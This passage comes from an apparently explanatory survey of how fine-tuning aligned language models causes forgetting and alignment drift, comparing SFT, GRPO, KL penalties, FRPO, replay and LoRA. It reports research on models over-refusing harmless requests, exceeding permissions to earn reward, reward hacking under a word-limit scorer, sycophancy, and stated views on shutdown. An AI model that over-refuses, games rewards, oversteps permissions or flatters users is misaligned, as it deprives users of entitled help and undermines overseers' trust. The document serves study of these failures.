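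1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range.
2. If the drop exceeds 2 points, try lower rates; otherwise, try higher ones.
3. When the range is exhausted, keep the setting with the best joint utility.
4. Test the next larger batch size at that learning rate, and repeat the search only if joint utility improves.

When they applied this procedure to their existing results, it needed four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best setting on two tasks and came within 2.7 points of the best joint utility on the third. They found no way to avoid testing old abilities altogether. The training loss and the distance the weights had moved were similar in runs that forgot badly and runs that did not.

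### Does self-distillation still help?

In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the model trains on its own responses and learns from a copy of itself that can see a demonstration. Its developers presented it as a way to learn from demonstrations without the forgetting that SFT causes. Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for both methods by joint utility, then compared SDFT with SFT. The new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions. The drop in general capability is the average over nine kinds of ability, including two safety tests.

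| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | SDFT: gain | SDFT: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| 7B | Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| 7B | Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |
| 14B | Chemistry | 26.5 | 1.3 | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| 14B | Tool use | 7.6 | 1.6 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| 14B | Bar exam | 19.9 | 5.3 | 24.6 | 3.0 |

Neither method has a clear advantage on chemistry and tool use. SDFT is better on the bar exam, but even with SDFT, larger gains there required losing more general capability. When a loss of up to 3 points was allowed, the 7B model gained 18.5 points on the bar exam with SDFT and 7.3 with SFT. When the limit was 2 points, the gains were 8.6 and 7.3.

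SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates before forgetting became severe, but choosing a checkpoint still required the same care. Selecting the 7B model's checkpoint by chemistry score alone increased the drop in general capability by 3.2 points for SDFT and 7.1 for SFT, while adding about 1 and 2 points, respectively, to the chemistry gain.

Averages can hide a loss that matters for an assistant. After SDFT on chemistry, the 7B model's average fell by 3.2 points, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 15.6, from 73.3 to 57.7. SFT lowered the IFEval score by 9.0. A developer whose product depends on following instructions should set a separate limit on how far the IFEval score may fall.

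These comparisons have some weak points. For tool use, the researchers selected and evaluated checkpoints on the same 97 questions. Many of the bar exam's test questions are rewordings of training questions, so the gains on it partly reflect memorisation. Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computation as SFT for training, or 1.3 times including evaluation. SDFT's developers reported a higher figure for training, 2.5 times.

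### Changes inside the network

Training may change more than output probabilities show. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT, then continued training a copy with a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.

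To find the attention heads that mattered, researchers replaced each head's activity with what it would have been for an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped. An algorithm then searched for a circuit, a small set of heads whose replacement was enough to change the answer to match the altered question. The original model's circuit had 297 heads, about half of the total. The SFT model's circuit kept about 52% of those heads, and the circuit of the model with further reinforcement learning kept about 68%.

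The reinforcement learning model also did better on earlier abilities, even though its output probabilities were further from the original model's. If that difference alone determined forgetting, it should have done worse. The researchers suggest that it may have kept more of the original model's internal mechanisms while using them to produce different text.

This is limited evidence against *RL's Razor*, which predicts forgetting from divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the tests of earlier abilities. The circuits also came from chemistry questions, so the overlap doesn't directly show whether the heads needed for code or common sense were preserved. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the result covers only what it adds after SFT, in one model and on one task. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a low KL divergence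 as proof that a model has kept its earlier abilities.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Larger models provide clearer evidence that on-policy training can also cause losses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model gained where the other lost. SFT on solutions from a larger Qwen model caused broader losses, and Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. That SFT used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the same as in Joshi and colleagues' aggressive run, so gentler settings might have reduced the damage.

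Cheng and colleagues attribute the mixed results of reinforcement learning to changes in how the model approaches problems. They sorted Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy, such as working out a formula or trying every possibility. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. In their mathematical model, training strengthens the strategies that worked on the training problems, and performance drops on tasks that need a different one. Staying close to the original model does not prevent this, because the trained model can keep its old preferences among the remaining strategies and still lose the one a task needs.

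Testing with a single attempt per question may not show the loss. In the experiments, the success rate on the first try most often rose while the number of problems solved in 1,024 tries fell. First-try success matters more for an assistant that answers once, but the number solved in 1,024 tries matters to a developer who plans further reinforcement learning, because that training can only reinforce solutions the model still produces.

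A word limit could have a similar effect. If short answers always earn the reward, the model may stop writing out the steps of a calculation, even for problems it can solve only that way.

### Skills and changes of manner

Most of these experiments taught a skill or a body of knowledge, such as chemistry, law or arithmetic. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple mathematical model that a change of style can cause errors by itself. Training a model to give shorter answers might still do less damage than teaching it a subject, since it requires no new knowledge.

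In their model, each answer has several wordings, such as "4", "four" and "The answer is 4". The teacher is always correct but uses some wordings more often than others. Suppose the right answer has two wordings with probabilities of 30% each, and the wrong answer has two with probabilities of 38% and 2%. The right answer is more probable overall, at 60%, but a model that outputs the most probable wording gives the wrong answer. Learning a strong preference for certain wordings can cause this error on questions that the model used to get right.

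Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, SFT causes such errors on an earlier task for a period of training, while reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness causes none. The errors disappear after enough small SFT updates. The proof covers a one-layer model that outputs a single token, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in a real assistant.

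The proof that reinforcement learning is safe also doesn't apply to the word limit. It requires a reward that ignores style, so that training leaves the model's preferences among wordings unchanged, but a reward based on word count depends on style and ignores correctness.

Training on IFEval's instructions is the best available guide to the size of the loss. With GRPO or gentle SFT, the larger models lost between 0.2 and 3.4 points on other tests. The effect on conversation is harder to predict. Chen and colleagues' Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval before training and 43.1% after GRPO on these instructions, but 23.5% after SFT at the original settings. Yet Tülu 3 8B lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval 2 score when Pyatkin and colleagues trained it with GRPO on similar instructions. They trained for longer and put up to six constraints in a prompt, which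 may explain the drop.

Some of the measured drop may come from the new behaviour rather than from lost ability. An assistant trained to keep to 100 words will score badly on a test that requires a 60-line program, whether or not it can still write one. The developer can check by rerunning the benchmark with an instruction that lifts the limit. If the score recovers, the model still has the ability, and the developer then has to decide whether the limit should apply to such requests.

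## What happens to the alignment the model already had?

An adapted model can keep its scores on general knowledge and programming and still refuse fewer dangerous requests, or agree more readily with a user who is wrong. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked for such changes in two Qwen and two Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, all of them already aligned. They trained each model on mathematics problems and, separately, on programming problems. For each task they used SFT on reference solutions in some runs and GRPO with an automatic check in others. They then compared the trained models with the originals on 15 aspects of alignment:

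- **Safety:** refusing harmful requests, and still refusing when the user disguises them.
- **Factuality:** avoiding common misconceptions, and not inventing facts.
- **Stability of views:** keeping the same position when a question is reworded, and not adopting the user's opinion just to agree (sycophancy).
- **Social harm:** avoiding toxic language and stereotypes.
- **Controllability:** accepting correction or shutdown, plus five related traits, such as seeking power. The tests are multiple-choice questions, so they measure stated preferences, not actions.
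- **Following instructions:** the IFEval benchmark.

### Testing whether alignment stayed the same

An ordinary significance test checks whether a change differs from zero. On a small benchmark it can easily miss a real loss, so "no significant change" is weak evidence that alignment has survived. Elcock and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that the change is small. A measure counts as equivalent to its starting value only if one test rules out a fall of more than 5 percentage points and another rules out a rise of more than 5.

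Suppose the 100-word assistant refused 90% of harmful requests before training and 89% afterwards. With 1,000 requests in each test, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3.7 to +1.7 points, which is within the five-point margin, so the two rates count as equivalent. With 100 requests, the interval runs from −9.5 to +7.5 and the result is indeterminate. Five points is a generous margin for refusals, though, because a model that answered two or three more harmful requests in every 100 could still pass.

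The 15 measures on four models give 60 results, each averaged over the two tasks:

| Training | Average size of change | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.96 points | 18 | 32 | 10 |
| GRPO | 1.53 points | 3 | 47 | 10 |

The changes under SFT ranged from −26.0 to +18.4 points and were largest in controllability and safety. Thirty were declines and 28 were improvements, so averaging them into a single alignment score would have hidden most of these changes.

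All three shifts under GRPO occurred in Llama-3.1-8B, whose starting scores on those measures were unusual. The model improved on two of them, refusing more disguised harmful requests and endorsing fewer stereotypes. But it also declined fewer questions on a hallucination benchmark, and its hallucination rate rose sharply.

Stopping SFT early may not avoid these changes, because some appear early in training. Some measures, such as sycophancy, moved away from their starting values and later partly recovered, while others kept getting worse. During mathematics training, Qwen2.5-3B's IFEval score had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint tested, and by 11.8 points at the end. In the GRPO runs, the measures stayed close to their starting values throughout.

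The SFT runs used learning rates of $1\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$ and made up to ten passes over the data. Gentler settings might have narrowed the gap, a weakness this comparison shares with many others of forgetting. Each combination of model, method and task was trained only once, but the difference between 18 shifted results and three is too large to be explained by chance in one or two runs.

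### Adding a KL penalty to SFT

The GRPO runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, and ordinary SFT has none. Elcock and colleagues therefore tried adding one to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL-SFT}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

They computed the divergence over every possible next token at each position, which avoids the errors of estimating it from samples. The coefficients are not comparable with those in GRPO, because here the penalty competes with the SFT loss and not with a score. The results cover two of the models, with the benchmarks split into finer parts, for 112 measures in all:

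| β | Average size of change | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SFT) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The largest penalty coefficient halved the average change, but SFT still preserved alignment less well than GRPO, so the penalty is probably not the main reason for GRPO's advantage. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that removing the penalty from GRPO usually made little difference.

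The penalty pulls every measure back towards the original model, including those that SFT had improved. If an aligned model agrees with users too readily and the new training happens to correct this, a large β will undo part of the correction.

### What changes inside the model

As a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can test how clearly these numbers separate two kinds of input, such as harmful and harmless requests, by running many examples of each through the model, averaging the activations for each kind, and measuring the distance between the two averages.

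Elcock and colleagues did this for seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, and divided the distance after training by the distance before. SFT brought the averages closer together for several concepts, so the model separated the two kinds of case less clearly than before. GRPO left the distances almost unchanged, and SFT with a KL penalty came in between. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values.

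Models whose internal distances had changed more also tended to behave more differently. The absolute correlation ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking, and was 0.81 for refusal. A developer could use the distances as a warning during training, since measuring them requires no generated responses or grader. But they can't replace tests of behaviour, because under SFT the activations kept moving away from the original model's even while some behaviours were partly recovering.

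### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

Mathematics and programming are favourable cases for reinforcement learning because a correct solution is rarely either safe or unsafe. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with such tasks in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They gave Qwen2.5 models 1,418 harmful requests from five collections and used a classifier to judge the responses. On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

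The average for RLVR is misleadingly favourable for a developer with an aligned model, because three of the six models had not been instruction-tuned before RLVR. One of these three lowered the average considerably, as its rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails, the largest collection, fell from 62.6% to 38.0%. The table gives the BeaverTails rates for the models that had been instruction-tuned before RLVR.

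| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The rise of 5.8 points in the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model is nearly four times its standard error, although the four smaller collections show no clear change. Cho and colleagues tested only for an increase in the pooled average, so their high p-value doesn't establish that safety was unchanged. Other developers trained the SFT models using their own data, so the comparison between methods is less direct than Elcock and colleagues', but SFT did far more damage in both studies.

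Cho and colleagues also worked out when training should leave safety alone. Their result uses the optimal policy's multiplier for each response, $w=e^{r/\beta}$. If $s$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the change in the share of safe responses is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

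The covariance in the numerator is zero if safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to score well. That holds for a mathematics checker that gives every response to a dangerous request a score of 0. It need not hold for a word counter. Suppose the 100-word assistant refuses a certain dangerous request 95% of the time, usually with a long explanation, and answers it the other 5% of the time:

- One refusal in ten is within the limit, which is 9.5% of all responses.
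- Half of the harmful answers are within the limit, which is 2.5% of all responses.

A policy that always complies with the limit and keeps these proportions refuses 79% of the time (9.5 out of 12). The word limit has made harmful answers four times as common, though nobody rewarded them for being harmful. If refusals were usually shorter than harmful answers, the same scorer would make the model safer on this request. Before training, the developer can check which case applies by comparing how often the aligned model's safe and unsafe responses pass.

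The formula describes each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the optimum. In practice, updates to shared weights can change behaviour on prompts outside the training set, so a covariance of zero doesn't guarantee that the model will stay safe.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tests a reward that directly conflicts with alignment, using tasks in which a model earns more reward by exceeding its permissions. Before training, the model completed the task without breaking the rules in 72.9% of attempts under restricted permission. Training on the task reward alone lowered this rate to 25.0%. Training with a reward that also subtracted points for violations raised it to 91.7%, and the model did more useful work than before training. An automatic reward can therefore strengthen existing alignment if it covers the behaviour at risk.

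### Restoring lost alignment

A developer who finds that safety has slipped might try to train it back in. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's general ability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, arithmetic and reasoning. They took models whose safeguards had been deliberately weakened and retrained them on existing public datasets of human comparisons, using six fine-tuning methods.

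DPO was the most effective method overall for restoring safety, but it also reduced general ability the most. The loss was noticeable in Llama 3.1, whereas Gemma 2 stayed about as capable as before. When Gemma 2 had kept most of its safeguards, three of the six methods for restoring safety made it less safe. Repeatedly weakening and restoring a model's safeguards reduced its general ability and made each further change harder.

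An ordinary adaptation should do less damage than a deliberate attack, so the model may need less repair. The developer still has the original model, though. Retraining it with a better scorer or gentler settings avoids the side effects of a repair and is probably the better choice unless the adaptation was very expensive.

### When the target behaviour is a refusal policy

The changes in alignment described so far have been side effects, but a developer may also want to change alignment on purpose. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant might decline. In that case the score measures refusals directly, so the policy should move away from the reference model on one topic and stay close to it on all others.

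In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to refuse less on one topic can also reduce its refusals on others. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse less on a single topic and tested refusals on seven. Reducing Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity also lowered its refusal score on a topic labelled safety from 94 to 64 out of 100, while the other five scores moved by about 6 points at most. Reducing refusals on the safety topic had much wider effects. The table gives Mistral's refusal scores, including scores from a second run in which the researchers added examples of refusals on other topics to the training data.

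| Topic | Before | Safety refusals reduced | With refusals on other topics added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

The added examples fully restored refusals on cybersecurity but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. MMLU fell by only about a point in the first run, partly because the researchers selected checkpoints that had kept their MMLU scores. A test of general knowledge would therefore not have revealed the spillover.

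The spillover followed a pattern that a developer could look for in advance. In Mistral's early layers, the activations for cybersecurity overlapped most with those for safety, while the activations for safety overlapped with those for all the other topics. Mushtaq and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may differ with GRPO, but a revised refusal policy still needs tests on topics the revision does not mention.

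#### Refusing too much

Training a model to refuse more, by contrast, can make it refuse harmless requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces this to pretraining, in which models learn similar representations for dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, so later training on one kind also affects the other. For instance, a question about how to kill a computer process shares wording with questions about violence.

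According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the choice of harmless examples in safety training data greatly affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In one experiment with Llama 2, adding general-purpose instructions to the training sharply increased such refusals. Harmless examples built from phrases in the harmful ones kept such refusals much lower and still improved safety.

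The scorer can also cover both errors, as Rule Based Rewards do. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to responses that meet both the safety and the helpfulness requirements for the request. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses separate rewards for harmless prompts. They check that the model's reasoning identifies the prompt as harmless and that the answer is correct, helpful and consistent with the reasoning.

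GRPO loses training signal on an aligned model because the model already responds to most dangerous requests in the same way. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) calls this loss advantage collapse. Its remedy recovers some of the signal and reduces safety errors by up to 33%, with few unnecessary refusals.

### Agreeing with the user

Researchers often blame sycophancy on human preference data, because people tend to rate agreement highly. If so, replacing the annotators with a rule might remove the problem. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy after every training stage of three open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, ended with an RLVR stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after that stage.

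| Test | OLMo 3: before | OLMo 3: after | Tülu 3: before | Tülu 3: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the user's opinion | 81.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 63.8 | 67.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice | 87.9 | 86.8 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

RLVR did not reduce sycophancy by more than about a point on any test, and in OLMo 3 it raised agreement with the user's opinions by 11.7 points, more than either SFT or DPO had. The experiment doesn't show which part of that stage caused the increase, but the small change in Tülu 3 suggests that such an increase isn't inevitable. Across the three models, most sycophancy was already present after SFT, so a developer who trains on another model's responses should check those responses for flattery.

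When measuring sycophancy, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar et al., 2026) separates how strongly a user's claim pushes the model from how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. Further training usually makes models hold their answers more firmly, so they may change fewer answers even though the user's claim influences them just as much. This firmness also makes it harder for a user to correct a wrong answer.

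Yao and colleagues also found that base models mostly kept a correct answer when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", whereas models trained further gave it up more often. A test with a single question would not detect this, so the developer should include conversations in which the user objects.

### Admitting ignorance

The reward is a plausible explanation for the rise in hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B. A mathematics checker gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *KARL* (2026), a paper on reducing hallucinations, cites earlier evidence that standard RLVR makes models more confident and less likely to abstain.

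Paying the model for abstaining can cause the opposite problem. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple rule for which way GRPO will push. Suppose that "I don't know" always earns $b$, a correct answer earns $r$, and the model's answers are correct with probability $p$. Answering earns $pr$ on average, so training favours answering when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

and abstaining when the ratio is below 1. A small model that they trained on school mathematics started with an accuracy of 70%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the tipping point is a payment of 0.70 for abstaining. In their experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and finding bugs in code, no run with a starting ratio above 1 collapsed into giving only the guaranteed response. Some runs slightly below 1 also escaped, because the model's success rate rose quickly enough during training. These runs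 did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, and doing so moves the tipping point.

The 100-word assistant is well below it. "I don't know" always passes the word counter and earns 1, while a real answer passes only about 20% of the time, so the ratio is 0.2. Once the model starts to sample "I don't know", training will reinforce it, even on questions the model can answer. Multiplying the word check by a completeness grade stops "I don't know" from automatically earning 1, but if the grader gives every "I don't know" a 0, training again favours guessing.

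*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

The mix of training questions has a similar effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained a search agent with different shares of unanswerable questions. With none, the agent declined 0.5% of test questions and answered 47% correctly. With 10%, it declined 6% and its accuracy was about the same. With 30%, it declined 52% and answered only 31% correctly, although the answers it gave were more reliable. Tests after training should therefore include both questions the original model could answer and unanswerable ones.

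## What else limits the losses?

The usual KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on prompts from the new task. A developer can also make the aligned model more robust before adaptation, protect its behaviour on other text during training, or move the adapted model part of the way back towards the original afterwards.

### Making the aligned model harder to damage

Two aligned models can have the same average score and still differ in how easily later training lowers it. Suppose a scorer grades replies to dangerous requests from 0 to 1. Model A gets 0.9 for every reply. Model B gets 1 for 90% of its replies and 0 for the rest, so it also averages 0.9. If fine-tuning on an unrelated task makes B's bad replies as common as its good ones, its average falls to 0.5. That takes a KL divergence of only $0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.9)=0.51$ nats. Changing how often A gives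 each of its replies would leave its average at 0.9, because they all score the same.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train the aligned model to be more like A. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), maximises the worst average score among all the models near the one in training:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\min_{Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]\le\rho$$

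Here $\pi_\theta$ is the future aligned model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, and $Q$ is any model that later fine-tuning might produce. The radius $\rho$ limits the average divergence over all prompts, so $Q$ can diverge widely on a new task's prompts if it stays close on the others. The developer doesn't need to know what the new task will be.

Nobody could search through every possible $Q$, but the minimum has a closed form. FRPO replaces the average score for each prompt with

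$$-\tau\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\right]$$

A small τ gives low-scoring responses more weight, while a very large τ weights all responses almost equally, which makes FRPO equivalent to GRPO. At τ = 0.2, model A still gets 0.9 but model B gets only 0.45. FRPO differs from GRPO only in how it combines the scores in a group, so training takes no more compute.

Sabbaghi and colleagues used FRPO or GRPO to train Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of about 7 billion parameters, with automatic scores on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or school mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO models kept refusing harmful requests more often than the GRPO models did. They also learned the new task equally well, so the extra safety didn't come from a failure to adapt. The Mistral model, for example, scored 56.2% on the mathematics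 test after FRPO and 55.5% after GRPO.

To find a realistic radius, the researchers fine-tuned the Mistral models in 48 settings. They varied the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, used full or partial weight updates, and made one or two passes over each of the two datasets. Most settings moved the model between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from its starting point. Beyond about 0.3, the helpfulness score collapsed, so a developer would reject those models. FRPO kept a higher safety score than GRPO across the range.

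Fully complying with the 100-word limit takes only about 0.012 nats per token, so an adaptation that comes near 0.3 has changed the model far more than the limit requires.

The best τ for safety, 0.2, fell within the range the theory predicted. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the radius in the formula applies to whole responses, but the researchers used a per-token divergence for it.

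They also tested whether FRPO could protect a skill. They trained a Qwen mathematics model with each method and then fine-tuned it on code:

| Mathematics training | Mathematics before code training | Mathematics after | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0% | 42.3% | 62.5% |
| FRPO, τ = 10 | 73.0% | 44.5% | 62.2% |
| FRPO, τ = 2 | 73.0% | 64.5% | 62.4% |
| FRPO, τ = 0.1 | 71.6% | 54.6% | 61.7% |

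With τ = 2, FRPO kept 22 points more than GRPO at no cost in code, although it still lost 8.5 points.

The protection involved more of a trade-off when the later training was also reinforcement learning. The researchers used GRPO to make the models more helpful on 15,000 complex prompts. Responses grew longer, and answers to unsafe requests became more detailed. Models trained with a smaller τ stayed safer but gained slightly less helpfulness.

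Only developers who control the aligned model's earlier training, or can afford another round of it, can use FRPO. It protects only what its scorer measures, so a model trained to preserve its refusals may still lose coding ability. It may also make those refusals harder to change if the developer later wants to. Some older defences against harmful fine-tuning obstruct all learning. Llama-3-TAR, a model with such a defence, fitted the new data poorly, and its helpfulness fell to about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

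### Guarding prompts outside the new task

If the 100-word assistant trains only on questions about travel and cooking, the KL penalty doesn't stop it from drifting on a request for malware. Its response to that request can still change, because every update changes weights that the model uses for both. Raising β doesn't fix this, because it only increases the penalty for drift on the training prompts.

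Replay closes it by adding text from outside the new task to the training. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, add a second loss on such text:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid z_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid z_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of replayed text, $z_{<t}$ is the part before position $t$, and γ is the weight on the penalty. At each position, the program computes the exact divergence over every possible next token.

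Ideally, the replayed text would come from the aligned model's original training data, but most developers don't have it. Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. In one experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, including adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, learning each new task made it forget the earlier ones. When the researchers froze a copy of the model before each task and added examples generated by that copy to the training data, the model forgot none of the earlier tasks.

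An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from, because it is trained to respond to a user's question and no list of questions covers everything it has learned. When the researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty on this self-generated text removed almost all the forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on pretraining text from another model family, OLMo 3.

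The training objective used on the replayed text matters as much as the text's source. When Marek and colleagues trained Llama to predict the OLMo text token by token, it forgot more than it did without replay. Ordinary prediction teaches the model to imitate the new text. The KL penalty only discourages changes from the reference model's predictions on that text, so it has no effect at the start of training, when the two models are identical. On text that the reference model wrote, both objectives push the model in the same direction on average, but ordinary prediction is noisier because it treats each sampled token as the only right answer.

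Replay also allows faster training. Lower learning rates reduce forgetting, as the comparisons of SFT settings showed, but halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high rate and finish sooner without much forgetting.

However, a model needs spare capacity for what it learns. The researchers trained two models, each with 6 million parameters, on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then taught both Spanish. The first learned Spanish without losing English. The second was close to the limit of what it could store, and it lost some English with every gain in Spanish, even with the penalty. Many small commercial models have had similarly long training. A word limit adds much less information than a language, so capacity is less likely to be the obstacle for the 100-word assistant.

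These results come from supervised training, mostly of models with 46 million parameters or fewer. A developer could in principle add the same loss to GRPO, but the experiments don't test that combination.

#### Choosing what to replay

Replay can work against the target behaviour. If the developer replays the assistant's own answers to everyday questions, 80% of them will be long. The penalty then pushes the policy to keep writing long answers. With the two models in this order, the penalty grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving those answers approaches zero.

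Document-like text doesn't conflict with the word limit, because the limit doesn't apply to an essay on Cinderella. But such text contains few refusals, so it may not preserve the assistant's refusals. The developer therefore also needs a set of prompts on which the assistant should behave exactly as before, such as dangerous requests or requests for a full contract. If the original refusals are long, someone has to decide whether the limit applies to them.

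Even a small set of safety prompts can help. Sabbaghi and colleagues took 5% of their safety prompts, had the aligned model answer them again, and mixed the answers into the mathematics training data. This reduced the loss of safety, and combining it with FRPO worked best. The set should still cover many topics, since the refusals that Mushtaq and colleagues added protected some topics much better than others.

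### Changing fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. This saves a great deal of memory, and many developers also expect it to protect the model's earlier abilities. Biderman and colleagues gave this expectation a memorable title in 2024, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*.

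Recent experiments give less reason for confidence in LoRA. The drop from 73.0% to 42.3% in mathematics after code training happened with LoRA at rank 16. Sabbaghi and colleagues chose LoRA because full fine-tuning also caused a substantial drop, so LoRA may have retained more, but it still gave little protection. Their learning rate was $5\times10^{-5}$, the same as in the aggressive SFT runs that Joshi and colleagues criticised, and a lower rate might have reduced the loss.

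Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on mathematics and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, though, and LoRA often needs a higher one, so the comparison may be unfair to it. Even so, training only a small number of weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour.

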